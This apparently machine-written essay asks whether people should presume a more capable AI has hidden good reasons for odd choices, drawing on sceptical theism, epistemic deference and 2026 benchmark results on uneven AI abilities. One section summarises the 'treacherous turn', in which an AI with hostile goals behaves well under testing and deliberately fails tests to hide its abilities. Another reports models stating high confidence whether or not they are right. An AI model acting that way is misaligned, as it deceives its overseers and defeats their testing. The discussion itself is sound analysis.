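# Uneven AI Abilities and the Presumption That a More Capable System Has Good Reasons

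## Why a more capable agent is presumed to have reasons we cannot see

A novice watches a chess grandmaster move a rook to a square where it seems to do nothing. The novice can't find the point of the move but usually concludes that it has one. People trust surgeons and structural engineers in the same way, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) extend this trust to machines. They hold that people who watch a system far more capable than themselves should presume there is a good reason for its choices, even when they can't see one. This default is the presumption of unseen reasons.

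The presumption depends on the agent being far more capable, and an AI system may be far more capable than people overall but not at the kind of task it is doing when it makes a puzzling choice. If a chess grandmaster puts an empty kettle on the stove, we don't assume there is a deep plan behind it. The question is whether a person who sees no good reason for an AI system's choice can sometimes conclude that there probably isn't one, even though the system outperforms people on most things.

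### Rowe's fawn and the noseeum inference

Philosophers of religion worked out the logic of this presumption in a debate about suffering, decades before anyone applied it to AI. In 1979, William Rowe described a fawn that is caught in a forest fire, suffers terribly and dies. Later writers often pair the fawn with a real case, the murder of a five-year-old girl. A perfectly good and all-powerful God could have prevented both. If God exists, God must have had a reason for permitting them, presumably that doing so was the only way to obtain some greater good or prevent some worse evil. Rowe argued that some suffering has no such reason, and that God therefore does not exist.

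The argument depends on whether anyone can know that a given instance of suffering has no justifying reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* reconstructs the support for this premise as a failed search for such a reason. The fawn's pain does not result from its own free choices or build its character, and the other candidates also fail. After long reflection no outweighing good comes to mind, so, on this argument, there probably isn't one. The philosopher Stephen Wykstra later called this last step, from seeing no such good to concluding that there is none, a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect too small to see.

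The inference from a failed search for a reason claims only that there is probably no reason, so pointing out that a hidden reason is possible does not refute it. The inference is sometimes a good one. *Grounds for Belief in God Aside, Does Evil Make Atheism More Reasonable* (Howard-Snyder and Bergmann, 2001) gives two cases where this kind of inference works. Someone who rummages through the fridge and finds no milk can safely conclude that there is none. Garry Kasparov, watching two novices play chess and seeing no way for one of them to get out of check, can safely conclude that there is no way out. The paper also gives two cases where it fails. A person who looks at a distant garden and sees no slugs has very little evidence that there are none. A layperson who listens to leading physicists discuss the mathematics of quantum phenomena, and cannot make sense of it, has learned almost nothing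 about whether it makes sense.

### The CORNEA condition

The fridge and garden cases differ in whether the searcher would have found the thing if it had been there. Wykstra (1984), in *The humean obstacle to evidential arguments from suffering*, turned this into a general test and used it against Rowe. He called it CORNEA, a loose acronym for "Condition On ReasoNable Epistemic Access". *Evidential Arguments from Evil* quotes him as saying that Rowe's inference stands only if a God-justifying good "would likely be 'seeable'".

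Wykstra formulated several versions of the principle that are not obviously equivalent. According to the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person's belief in a claim based on some evidence is reasonable, at least at first glance, only if the person can reasonably think that, given their own abilities, the evidence would probably have been different if the claim were false.

The standard illustration is a doctor who drops a needle on the floor, picks it up, looks it over and announces that it is free of bacteria and viruses. A contaminated needle would have looked the same, as the doctor should know, so looking at it does not support the announcement. The inference therefore fails CORNEA, though the needle may well be clean.

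The condition applies to any subject, because it doesn't mention God. It also depends on what people may reasonably believe about their own powers of detection, so someone whose eyesight is good enough could still fail to meet it if they have no grounds to think so.

Applying CORNEA to the fawn means asking whether human beings would probably notice God's reason if God had one. Wykstra thought they would not, and compared them to an infant who cannot evaluate its parents' plans. The more intelligent and far-sighted the parents, the more of their plans aim at goods in a future the child cannot yet see. An all-knowing planner is the extreme case. This kind of reply is now called sceptical theism. It holds that human beings should doubt their ability to work out the plans of God, if there is one, and that this doubt undermines arguments from suffering. An atheist can accept both claims.

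Rowe got around CORNEA by reasoning from a sample instead of from what people can see. He argued that none of the goods people know of would justify permitting the fawn's suffering, so probably no good at all would. Michael Bergmann replied that nobody has good reason to think the known goods are representative of all goods.

Some sceptical theists go further and say that the good that justifies suffering may be a familiar one, and that only its connection to the suffering is hidden. They compare this to a novice watching a chess grandmaster. The novice knows the grandmaster is trying to win but cannot tell how a given move helps, and some moves may even seem to work against winning. Of the theological cases, this is the closest to AI, where people often set the system's goal themselves and are puzzled by the steps it takes.

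Sceptical theism establishes less than the presumption needs. Howard-Snyder and Bergmann claim only that nobody is in a position to judge whether a hidden reason is likely, or whether human beings would probably miss one. That is enough to block the step from "I see no reason" to "there is none". Even Wykstra's stronger version, on which people probably would miss a hidden reason, leaves open whether there is one. A believer who holds that the fawn's suffering is justified gets that from believing in God. Similarly, the novice who credits the grandmaster with a good move relies on the grandmaster's record of winning, not just on a low opinion of his own chess. The presumption of unseen reasons therefore has a negative part, that observers should discount their own failure to see a reason, and a positive part, that they should expect a reason to exist.

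### Efficient agents

In the literature on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced systems, gave the positive part an exact form. His definition appears in Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment. An agent is efficient relative to you, within a domain, if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance. (A domain, for present purposes, is a class of tasks within which success on one is good evidence of success on another.)

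The definition covers beliefs and actions separately. Even a superintelligence, meaning a system far beyond human ability in every area, may wrongly estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But nobody should expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10 percent too high, because the superintelligence could also follow any reasoning that revealed the error, and would already have corrected it. Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which can be badly wrong and sometimes collapse. Even so, a person who claims a repeatable method for predicting 10 percent moves within a month is almost certainly mistaken.

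An agent's actions are efficient if its strategy does at least as well, by its own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. Suppose someone argues that an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible would adopt a certain plan, and you can think of a plan that yields more paperclips. If the AI is efficient, it will not adopt the worse plan. If it does adopt the plan that seemed worse to you, either your plan has a flaw you missed or the AI's plan is better than it looks.

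Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine might lose to a moderately strong amateur, and a human opponent could notice quirks in its play, such as moving its queen more often than winning required. An ordinary player can find no such quirks in the 2015 engine. When it makes a move that looks poor, the player should conclude that the engine found something the player missed, or that the player's preferred move was worse than it seemed, rather than that the engine "just likes moving its pawns".

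The rule depends on the observer as well as the domain. According to Arbital, the chess programs of its day were not efficient relative to every human, because a top grandmaster with hours to think might have found a better move, and it would be wrong to dismiss that claim out of hand. Arbital also described instrumentally efficient agents as unknown outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe, where perfect play is possible. An agent counts as efficient without qualification only if it is efficient relative to all of humanity in all domains.

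A reader commenting on the Arbital article tried to show by argument alone that a generally superior AI would be efficient at every task. The reader assumed that an AI corrects any bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence is, by definition, better than people at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. It follows that the superintelligence could foresee and remove any error a person could foresee, and so it is efficient at every task. The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the second assumption, which is that general superiority includes the particular skill of knowing where one's own judgement goes wrong.

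### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considered what final goal people should give to a machine that might go on to shape the whole future. Since people could easily be wrong about morality, and even about what they want, he explored leaving part of the choice to the machine. In support he offered a "principle of epistemic deference", under which we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs would be "(probably, on most topics)" more likely than ours to be true.

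Retellings tend to omit the words in brackets. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* (2022), a short entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, states without qualification that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than those of human beings. Bostrom's own endnote, however, makes the exception explicit, saying that people should defer except on topics where they have good reason to think their own beliefs are more accurate. For example, a person may know what they are thinking at a given moment better than a machine that cannot scan brains. He then adds that the exception could be dropped if the superintelligence has access to human opinions, since people could also let it judge when those opinions deserve trust. This is close to the commenter's assumption about self-knowledge, as both assume that a generally superior machine can also recognize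 where it is not superior.

How much the exception matters depends on how even a system's abilities are. A capability profile is a system's level of ability in each of many domains, as opposed to one overall score. A jagged profile has very high ability in some domains and low ability in others, often in tasks that look alike to people. If the profile is smooth, "most topics" means nearly all of them, and the exception matters little. If it is jagged, the overall score isn't much use to an observer who doesn't know which topic is at hand.

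### Danaher's comparison

John Danaher, a legal scholar, noticed that another of Bostrom's arguments has the structure of sceptical theism. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) considers the proposal to test an advanced AI in a closed environment and release it only after it has repeatedly behaved well. Bostrom's objection was the "treacherous turn", in which a clever enough AI with hostile goals would realise it was being tested and behave well until people could no longer stop it. Good behaviour under test therefore does not show good intentions. As with the fawn, one person infers how things are from how they seem, and another rejects the inference by appealing to the limits of human understanding and the superior powers of the being in question.

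Danaher lists three differences between sceptical theism and Bostrom's argument about AI. First, God is maximally intelligent and powerful, while an AI would only be very intelligent and powerful. Second, God is supposed to have created everything, so every experience is some evidence of God's character, which is not true of an AI. Third, the sceptical theist blocks the inference from seemingly evil to really evil, while Bostrom blocks the inference from seemingly benign to really benign.

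Danaher thinks the likeness between sceptical theism and the treacherous turn matters because critics have argued that sceptical theism has serious consequences. If suffering may always serve some hidden good, a walker who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree seems to have no way of knowing whether to help. Danaher asks whether the treacherous turn has similar consequences. Since Bostrom allows that an AI might hide its intelligence and deliberately fail tests, any existing system might already be doing so, and ordinary experience with machines would count for very little. One could conclude that the idea is absurd and needs revision, or that the danger is worse than Bostrom thought and research should stop. Danaher sets out both arguments and uses the conflict between them to ask how much weight mere possibilities should carry in debates about AI.

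The treacherous turn concerns trust in a system's motives. The presumption of unseen reasons mostly concerns its competence, and blocks the inference that a choice is pointless because it looks pointless. In that respect it is closer to the case of Rowe's fawn. But motives still matter, because an efficient agent is efficient by its own preferences. The paperclip maker's oddest move may be an excellent way to get paperclips and give nobody else any reason to welcome it. A *good reason* is therefore a consideration that supports the choice given aims that the person judging it shares, not just the system's own aims.

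### Defeaters

The presumption is a default that further information can remove. Epistemologists call information that takes away the justification for a belief a defeater, and the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite belief. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief, but is not itself evidence about whether the belief is true. If a wall looks red, a reliable friend's statement that it is white is a rebutting defeater. The discovery that a red lamp is shining on the wall is an undercutting defeater, because the wall would look red under the lamp whatever its colour.

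A novice watching a chess match may believe that a rook move is good because a grandmaster played it. A second grandmaster could rebut that belief by explaining that the move loses by force. Or the novice might learn that a cousin who barely plays had taken the grandmaster's seat. The move could still be good, but the grandmaster's record would no longer be a reason to think so. A local weakness is a domain in which a system that is stronger than people overall is no better than the person judging it. At first sight, such a weakness would likewise remove the reason to trust the system's choice without showing that the choice is wrong.

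## How uneven the abilities of current AI systems are

A local weakness can undercut the presumption of unseen reasons only if real systems have such weaknesses, and many people who use AI models think they do. The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which an AI model improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy later wrote of "jagged intelligence". Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits both and describes how users see a model answer one question very well, then give a confidently wrong answer to another that differs only slightly in wording or context.

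The word "jagged" implies a comparison with people. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, makes that comparison part of the definition and adds that humans are jagged relative to each other. Human abilities would look just as uneven measured against a machine's, since people can recognise a friend across a dark street but can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. This is compatible with the idea of a local weakness, which also compares a system with the person judging it.

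The weaknesses of AI systems surprise people partly because we have learned from experience with other people which skills go together, and we expect the same of machines. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that these intuitions are badly wrong for AI systems, and gives the example of a coding agent that built a working chess-practice app but filled it with impossible positions.

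### Peaks in mathematics

The clearest examples of high ability are in research mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) of problems written by professional mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model it released in September 2026, OpenAI gives its own figure of 98 percent for the model's Tier 4 score, which it describes as the most the test can measure.

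AI systems have also worked on unsolved problems. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026), a Russian news report from December, describes a proof of the three-dimensional case of Hugo Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture. This case states that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon, which reportedly found the proof with very little human help. A second system then rewrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The report also credits Anthropic's Claude with a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about the complexity of algebraic computation, and AI in general with solving the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem.

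These are news reports, and some of the claims may not hold up. Pravda.ru's *Смоки, которые нельзя растянуть* describes an OpenAI result against the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. It notes that Lean has checked only some of the constructions and that mathematicians have just begun to study the manuscripts. But if even a few of the year's claims hold up, AI systems have done mathematics that almost none of the people who might judge them could do.

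A published proof shows a system at its best. Coey points out that best-case performance is what counts when one success is enough, as when a proof is easy to check. A laboratory can make many attempts and publish the one that worked. An observer therefore can't tell from a published proof how often the system's individual choices are good, even within mathematics.

Outside mathematics, how strong an AI system looks in its best areas often depends on which people the researchers compared it with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a preprint in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. The cases were extreme, the physicians were generalists, and the researchers didn't let them use search engines or consult colleagues. Claims about weaknesses need the same scrutiny,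 because "worse than people" can mean worse than beginners, worse than experts, or as good as people on average but less dependable.

### Games without instructions

The best candidate for a task on which AI does worse than a beginner is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and the games avoid words and cultural symbols, so the player has to work everything out by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games and that the best of the leading AI models at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent.

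The 100 percent human score means that every game had some human solvers, but the typical player may still have failed to finish a fair number of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they played it. Six or more people finished many of the games. In the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto puts the usual human score above 90 percent, but the selection rule doesn't guarantee a score that high.

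The 0.50 percent is not a success rate either. For each level that a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result:

score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent for that level. The score also depends on which human the model is compared with. At launch, this was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April paper describes a lower standard, a player near the middle of those who finished the level.

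Even so, the scoring alone can't account for the result. Later levels carry more weight, and in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total. A player who finished only the first level of every game, at the human pace, would score nearly 7 percent. The first level is deliberately easy, and most first-time players presumably finished it. So in March 2026 the leading models were probably worse at these games than an ordinary adult playing them for the first time.

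By September this was no longer true of the best system. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember between moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With this second harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 percent of levels. The human figures came from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation had not selected for skill at puzzles.

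OpenAI had already complained about the test conditions in July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, yet scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company retained the reasoning and summarised older material, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that using a standard setup, without special settings for each company, makes the comparison fair.

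Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. ARC Prize wants to compare models. Someone judging a model's particular choice needs to know how good the model is in the setup it is running in, since the same model may be worse than a beginner in one setup and better in another. But a better harness doesn't always help. The foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few of the public games. The model's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another game.

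### Long tasks and office work

In office work and programming, the leading systems seem more unreliable than incapable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test in which models must find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November, answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt is therefore between 62.5 percent, if it always fails the other questions, and about 91 percent, if all questions are equally hard for it (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). The report mentions no human group, so the result doesn't show that the model is worse than an analyst or even a trainee. OpenAI also claimed in September that GPT-6 Astra was the world's best computer use model,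 but that claim compares it only with other models.

Small error rates matter on long tasks. If a task has n steps and a model completes each with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. A model that succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks would then succeed on only a quarter of twenty-hour ones. Mineault and colleagues checked how closely models follow this pattern by dividing the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time by the length it completes 50 percent of the time, with length measured in human working time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, this ratio is about 0.3. It is about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people.

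A lower ratio means that the risk of failure falls as the work goes on, so success rates fall more slowly on very long tasks. People notice that something has gone wrong and change their approach. Models do this to some extent, but Mineault and colleagues find that the ratio did not improve from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos. Over the same period, the length of task that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from four minutes to sixteen hours. The comparison between people and models concerns how quickly success declines, so it doesn't show that people complete more of the tasks at any given length.

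One direct comparison with experts tested older systems. Margondai and colleagues cite a research engineering test reported in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Models can now complete much longer tasks, so this weakness relative to experts on long projects may no longer hold.

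Margondai and colleagues also describe how poorly language models judge their own reliability. When models state their confidence, they tend to claim 80 to 100 percent whether or not they are right, and common ways of training and testing them reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could itself judge when human opinions deserve more trust than its own. The models in these studies could not have done this well. However, the studies date from 2024 and 2025, and Margondai and colleagues give no measurement to support their claim that human experts know the limits of their own competence.

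### Household robots

The most striking figures come from robotics, though their human comparisons are the weakest. Margondai and colleagues report from the 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks. They assume a human success rate of 100 percent because people do such tasks routinely, which is reasonable for most adults.

Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes a newer test in which the company Artificial Analysis had nine leading language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. A separate controller kept the robot balanced, and each model had five practice runs per task. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, completing 61 of its 100 scored attempts. It played a toy piano and used an abacus without a failure, and all nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a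 warehouse. But no model put a single item of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials the models racked five dishes in total. Their main problem was grasping. Every time a model got a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between the robot's palms.

Any adult and most children can load a dishwasher, so in that sense the systems are far below novices. But the adult uses hands that they have practised with all their life, while the models wrote programs for an unfamiliar body. A fairer comparison would be a person operating the same simulated robot through code, and Laurente-Ticong mentions no such group. The control software also matters. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, one of OpenAI's Astra models stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, and in 10 of 10 after researchers changed the control software but not the model. The evidence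 supports the claim that the model and robot body together are far below novices, but it is much less clear that the model's judgement about how to load a dishwasher is worse than a beginner's.

### Why abilities are uneven

One explanation for this unevenness is how companies train models. The ARC Prize Foundation holds that current reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has broad knowledge and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. In such a field, a developer can have a model generate problems and attempt them, then train on the reasoning behind the attempts that pass the check, and repeat this millions of times. Mathematics done in the proof checker Lean meets both conditions almost perfectly, and so does much of programming. Advice about whether to trust a business partner does not, because there is no immediate way to check whether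 it is right.

The foundation therefore thinks "jagged intelligence" is an imprecise description. It holds that models are strong where they have had training and weak elsewhere, whereas human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of a field. That contrast seems too sharp, because people also reason poorly about subjects they know nothing about, as the layperson listening to physicists shows. But it does explain why models that could do research mathematics found games designed to resemble nothing in the training data so hard.

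Mineault and colleagues emphasize what the training data leave out. Models learn mostly from text, images and other traces of what people do, which seldom record the thinking that produced them. A finished proof, for example, doesn't show the author noticing that an earlier attempt was failing. The researchers list several abilities that models would therefore learn poorly from such data, including monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategy, common sense and understanding other people. To support this, they sort the tests that AI companies published with three leading models by the kind of ability involved, and find these abilities substantially underrepresented among the tests. This fits the theory but doesn't establish it, since companies may prefer to publish tests on which their models do well.

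Unevenness can also arise by chance. Gans imagines tasks along a line, with the points where the model has the correct answer scattered at random. The model interpolates between these points, and its uncertainty is greatest in the middle of each gap. For a task at distances a and b from the points on either side, the expected squared error is ab/(a + b), which is zero at either end of the gap.

Users meet long gaps more often than the average gap length suggests. Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the longer one, so the average span length weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, a random task falls in a gap that is on average twice as long as the average gap. An overall score that weights every gap equally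 will therefore make a system look more dependable than it is in use. But the model assumes the known points are placed at random, while companies choose where to collect data and build checks.

The oldest explanation for this unevenness concerns perception and movement. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about, which became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a much shorter time. People underrate how difficult the older skills are because they use them without conscious effort. This partly fits robots that can find their way around a warehouse but can't pick up a plate. It also fits the fact that people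 rarely write down how they grip things.

However, the evolutionary account also predicts that AI will struggle with skills it now performs well. Coey notes that AI has steadily matched or passed people at recognising faces, producing language and working out what others think, all of which evolution rewarded. He concludes that no skill will stay beyond AI for long just because it has a long evolutionary history, including whatever people use to judge which scientific questions are promising. But Mineault and colleagues count understanding other minds among the things models still do poorly. The two may have different tests in mind, and a model can pass a standard test of reasoning about beliefs and still misread a tense meeting.

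### How quickly weaknesses close, and whether they will last

ARC-AGI-3 offers an unusually clear record, because ARC Prize kept reporting scores under its own standard conditions.

| When (2026) | Model | Score under ARC Prize's standard conditions |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
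| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The July figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the last figure comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's December results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which is misleading because the two scores came from different harnesses. In a like-for-like comparison, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, still a very large gain for about two months.

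Other gaps have closed at a similar or slower pace. When ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, was released in 2025, leading systems scored under 5 percent. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded in 62 percent of 13,405 attempts. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In the robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, and its predecessor from September scored 46.1.

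Many people use less capable systems than these. The same ARC Prize table lists Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines released in November, at 96.5 percent on the original ARC puzzles and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A person who read in December that AI had mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games would have been wrong to assume that this model had.

It is also unclear how broadly a system has improved when its score goes up. After Claude Opus 5's jump in July, The Decoder reported that independent tests suggested narrower gains, and named specially labelled data and targeted training as plausible causes. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbers for colours in its reasoning, though nobody had mentioned the puzzles or the numbering to it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private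 games unlike the public ones, which makes narrow preparation harder but not impossible. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra made real progress in handling unfamiliar situations, within games that have fixed rules and closed goals. If training on a type of task removes a weakness, the weaknesses that people have measured will disappear first.

Several observations and forecasts support the view that AI abilities will remain uneven. Coey observed in May that AI systems' best performance kept rising while their worst stayed well below human level, so the difference between them was growing. Mineault and colleagues expect AI systems to remain unreliable on long tasks unless there is a change in how success declines with task length, and they doubt that more of the same data will bring that change. The ARC Prize Foundation expects AI to advance into new fields as companies find it worth paying for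 data and checks, which would leave unprofitable fields behind. It is also preparing a new test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. According to Faisal, the test targets what the organisers call the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

However, AI systems can quickly master a test they once did poorly on. When the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8 percent, Alberto wrote that a straight extrapolation would have AI systems exhaust the test by the end of the year, and with the Provider Adapter they did. New tests that AI fails are also weaker evidence than they seem, because their designers look for tasks that people can do and machines can't. Finding such tasks shows that they still exist, but not that they make up a large share of what people want done.

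Much of the disagreement comes from treating unevenness and local weakness as the same thing. A system that was a thousand times better than people at algebra and twice as good at laundry would be very uneven but have no local weakness in either. Gans argues that adding knowledge makes a system more reliable but leaves its relative unevenness unchanged. His bridge analogy shows why this remaining unevenness may be little help to someone trying to catch the system's mistakes. Suppose a span is safe if it is shorter than 6 metres. Doubling the number of supports turns spans of 2 and 8 metres into spans of 1 and 4. The long span is still four times as long as the short one, but both are now safe.

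When the gaps vary at random, some dangerous ones always remain, but they become rare as the density of known points increases. By Gans's formula, about 66 percent of tasks fall in gaps longer than 6 metres when the average gap is 5 metres. That share falls to about 31 percent when the density doubles, and to about 5 percent when it doubles again.

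## How a local weakness defeats the presumption

Large companies far outdo any one person at some things but not at others. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* suggests that Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any single Boeing engineer could. But a company the size of Microsoft, asked to play the board game Go in 2010, could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. Corporate strategy seems more like Go than like aircraft design, because nobody knows a good way to combine the strategic judgement of many people. Outsiders can therefore often think of a better plan than the company's own. According to Arbital, a company's share price commonly rises as soon as it drops a policy that many investors had known for years was a mistake, such as keeping its chief executive.

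A passenger who can't see why an aircraft maker shaped a plane's wings the way it did should assume that the engineers had a good reason. An experienced investor who can't see why the same company bought a failing hotel chain has much less cause to assume that the company had a good reason.

An AI system with uneven abilities can put people in the investor's position. Suppose a hospital schedules its nurses with a system that proves theorems and writes software better than anyone on the staff. One week the system puts three newly qualified nurses on the same night shift. The head nurse has drawn up the rota for twenty years. She shares the system's intended goals of safe care and fair hours, and she can't see any good reason for the choice.

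### From "overall" to "here"

The argument for presuming that there is a reason goes as follows.

1. The system is far more capable than the head nurse overall.
2. So the system is far more capable than she is at drawing up rotas.
3. When an agent is far more capable than a person in a domain, its choices there usually rest on good reasons, and the person will often fail to see them.
4. So there is probably a good reason for the night shift, and the head nurse's failure to see it is only weak evidence against one.

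Those who reply by pointing to uneven abilities accept premise 1 and do not dispute premise 3. They object to the step from premise 1 to premise 2. That step would be safe if a system's abilities rose together, but it is weaker the more they vary between domains. Gans treats this as a problem of information. Users care about how reliable the model is at their task, but they usually see only signs of its overall quality. He therefore expects them to give the model tasks it does badly and to do for themselves tasks it would have done well.

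*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses a definition of authority from the philosopher Jäger that does not infer authority from general ability. On this definition, an agent is an epistemic authority for a particular person, in a particular domain, at a particular time and for a particular goal, such as gaining knowledge. The agent must be in a substantially better position than that person to reach the goal in that domain, and the person must correctly believe this. No general level of knowledge makes an agent an authority for everyone. A system could therefore be an authority on rotas for a hospital's accountant but not for its head nurse, and it could become one for her next year, after an update.

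The strength of the reply depends on what the head nurse knows. If she knows only that systems of this kind have uneven abilities, premise 2 is less certain than it looked, but it may still be true, and even probable. If she also knows something specific about rotas, such as that in a trial the system's rotas worked out no better than those of experienced head nurses, then premise 2 is false and the argument gives her no reason to expect a hidden justification.

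Even the trial result doesn't show that the night shift was a bad idea, because a mediocre planner makes many sensible choices and this could be one of them. The result is therefore an undercutting defeater, not a rebutting one.

A similar disagreement arose in the comments on Yudkowsky's definition of an efficient agent. One commenter wrote that efficiency roughly means being "smarter in every way", whereas people usually discuss systems that are "smarter in some ways than humans". The commenter thought that going from some ways to every way changes little of interest, except how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. The safety problem and the system's economic value would stay much the same.

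That exception covers the head nurse's case. Checking a system's choices is one useful thing a person might do, and it is hopeless only if the system is better in the domain being checked. A commenter in the same thread defended the concept, arguing that efficiency is very plausible in an agent with enough raw cognitive power, but conceded that people often assume efficiency when their conclusion requires much less. The presumption of unseen reasons does require something close to superiority in every way if it is applied to everything a system does. Evidence that a system is smarter in some ways supports the presumption only for choices that depend on those abilities.

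### How one defeater removes another

At first the head nurse knows nothing about the system. She looks at the night shift, can't think of a reason for it, and concludes that there probably isn't one. Given her experience, this noseeum inference is reasonable.

Then she learns how capable the system is. It may have weighed something she would never think of, so her failure to see a reason now seems to be weak evidence that there is none. The capability gap has defeated her inference. It also gives her some reason to think the choice was good, since very capable agents usually choose well.

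Finally, she hears about the trial. The system's ability in mathematics is no longer much evidence of how good its rotas are, so it no longer gives her grounds to distrust her own judgement of them. The trial defeats the earlier defeater, and she can draw her original inference again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an everyday example of the first two steps. An employee believes the boss's explanation of a new policy because the boss gave it, then remembers that the boss has often given misleading explanations of such policies. To add the third step, suppose the employee realises that the misleading explanations came from the previous boss. The original reason for belief is then as good as it was at first, although the employee has learned nothing new about the policy.

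The inference is also no better than it was at the start. Suppose the technician who installed the system looks at the rota too and can't see a reason for the night shift. He knows nothing about nursing and couldn't have explained most of the hospital's sensible rotas, so his inference that there is no reason was poor even before he thought about the system's abilities. After he hears about the trial, it is still poor, but only because he doesn't understand the work.

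The trial measured the rotas that the system produced after whatever checking and consulting it did. If it had compensated for its weakness, those rotas would have been better. This is a reply to the objection that such a capable system would notice that it was bad at rotas and get help, which is similar to Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence could judge when to trust human opinions. The objection is stronger when the head nurse knows only that the system is poor at some component skill, such as predicting which staff will fall ill, and nobody has tested the finished rotas.

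### Why the reply does not work against God

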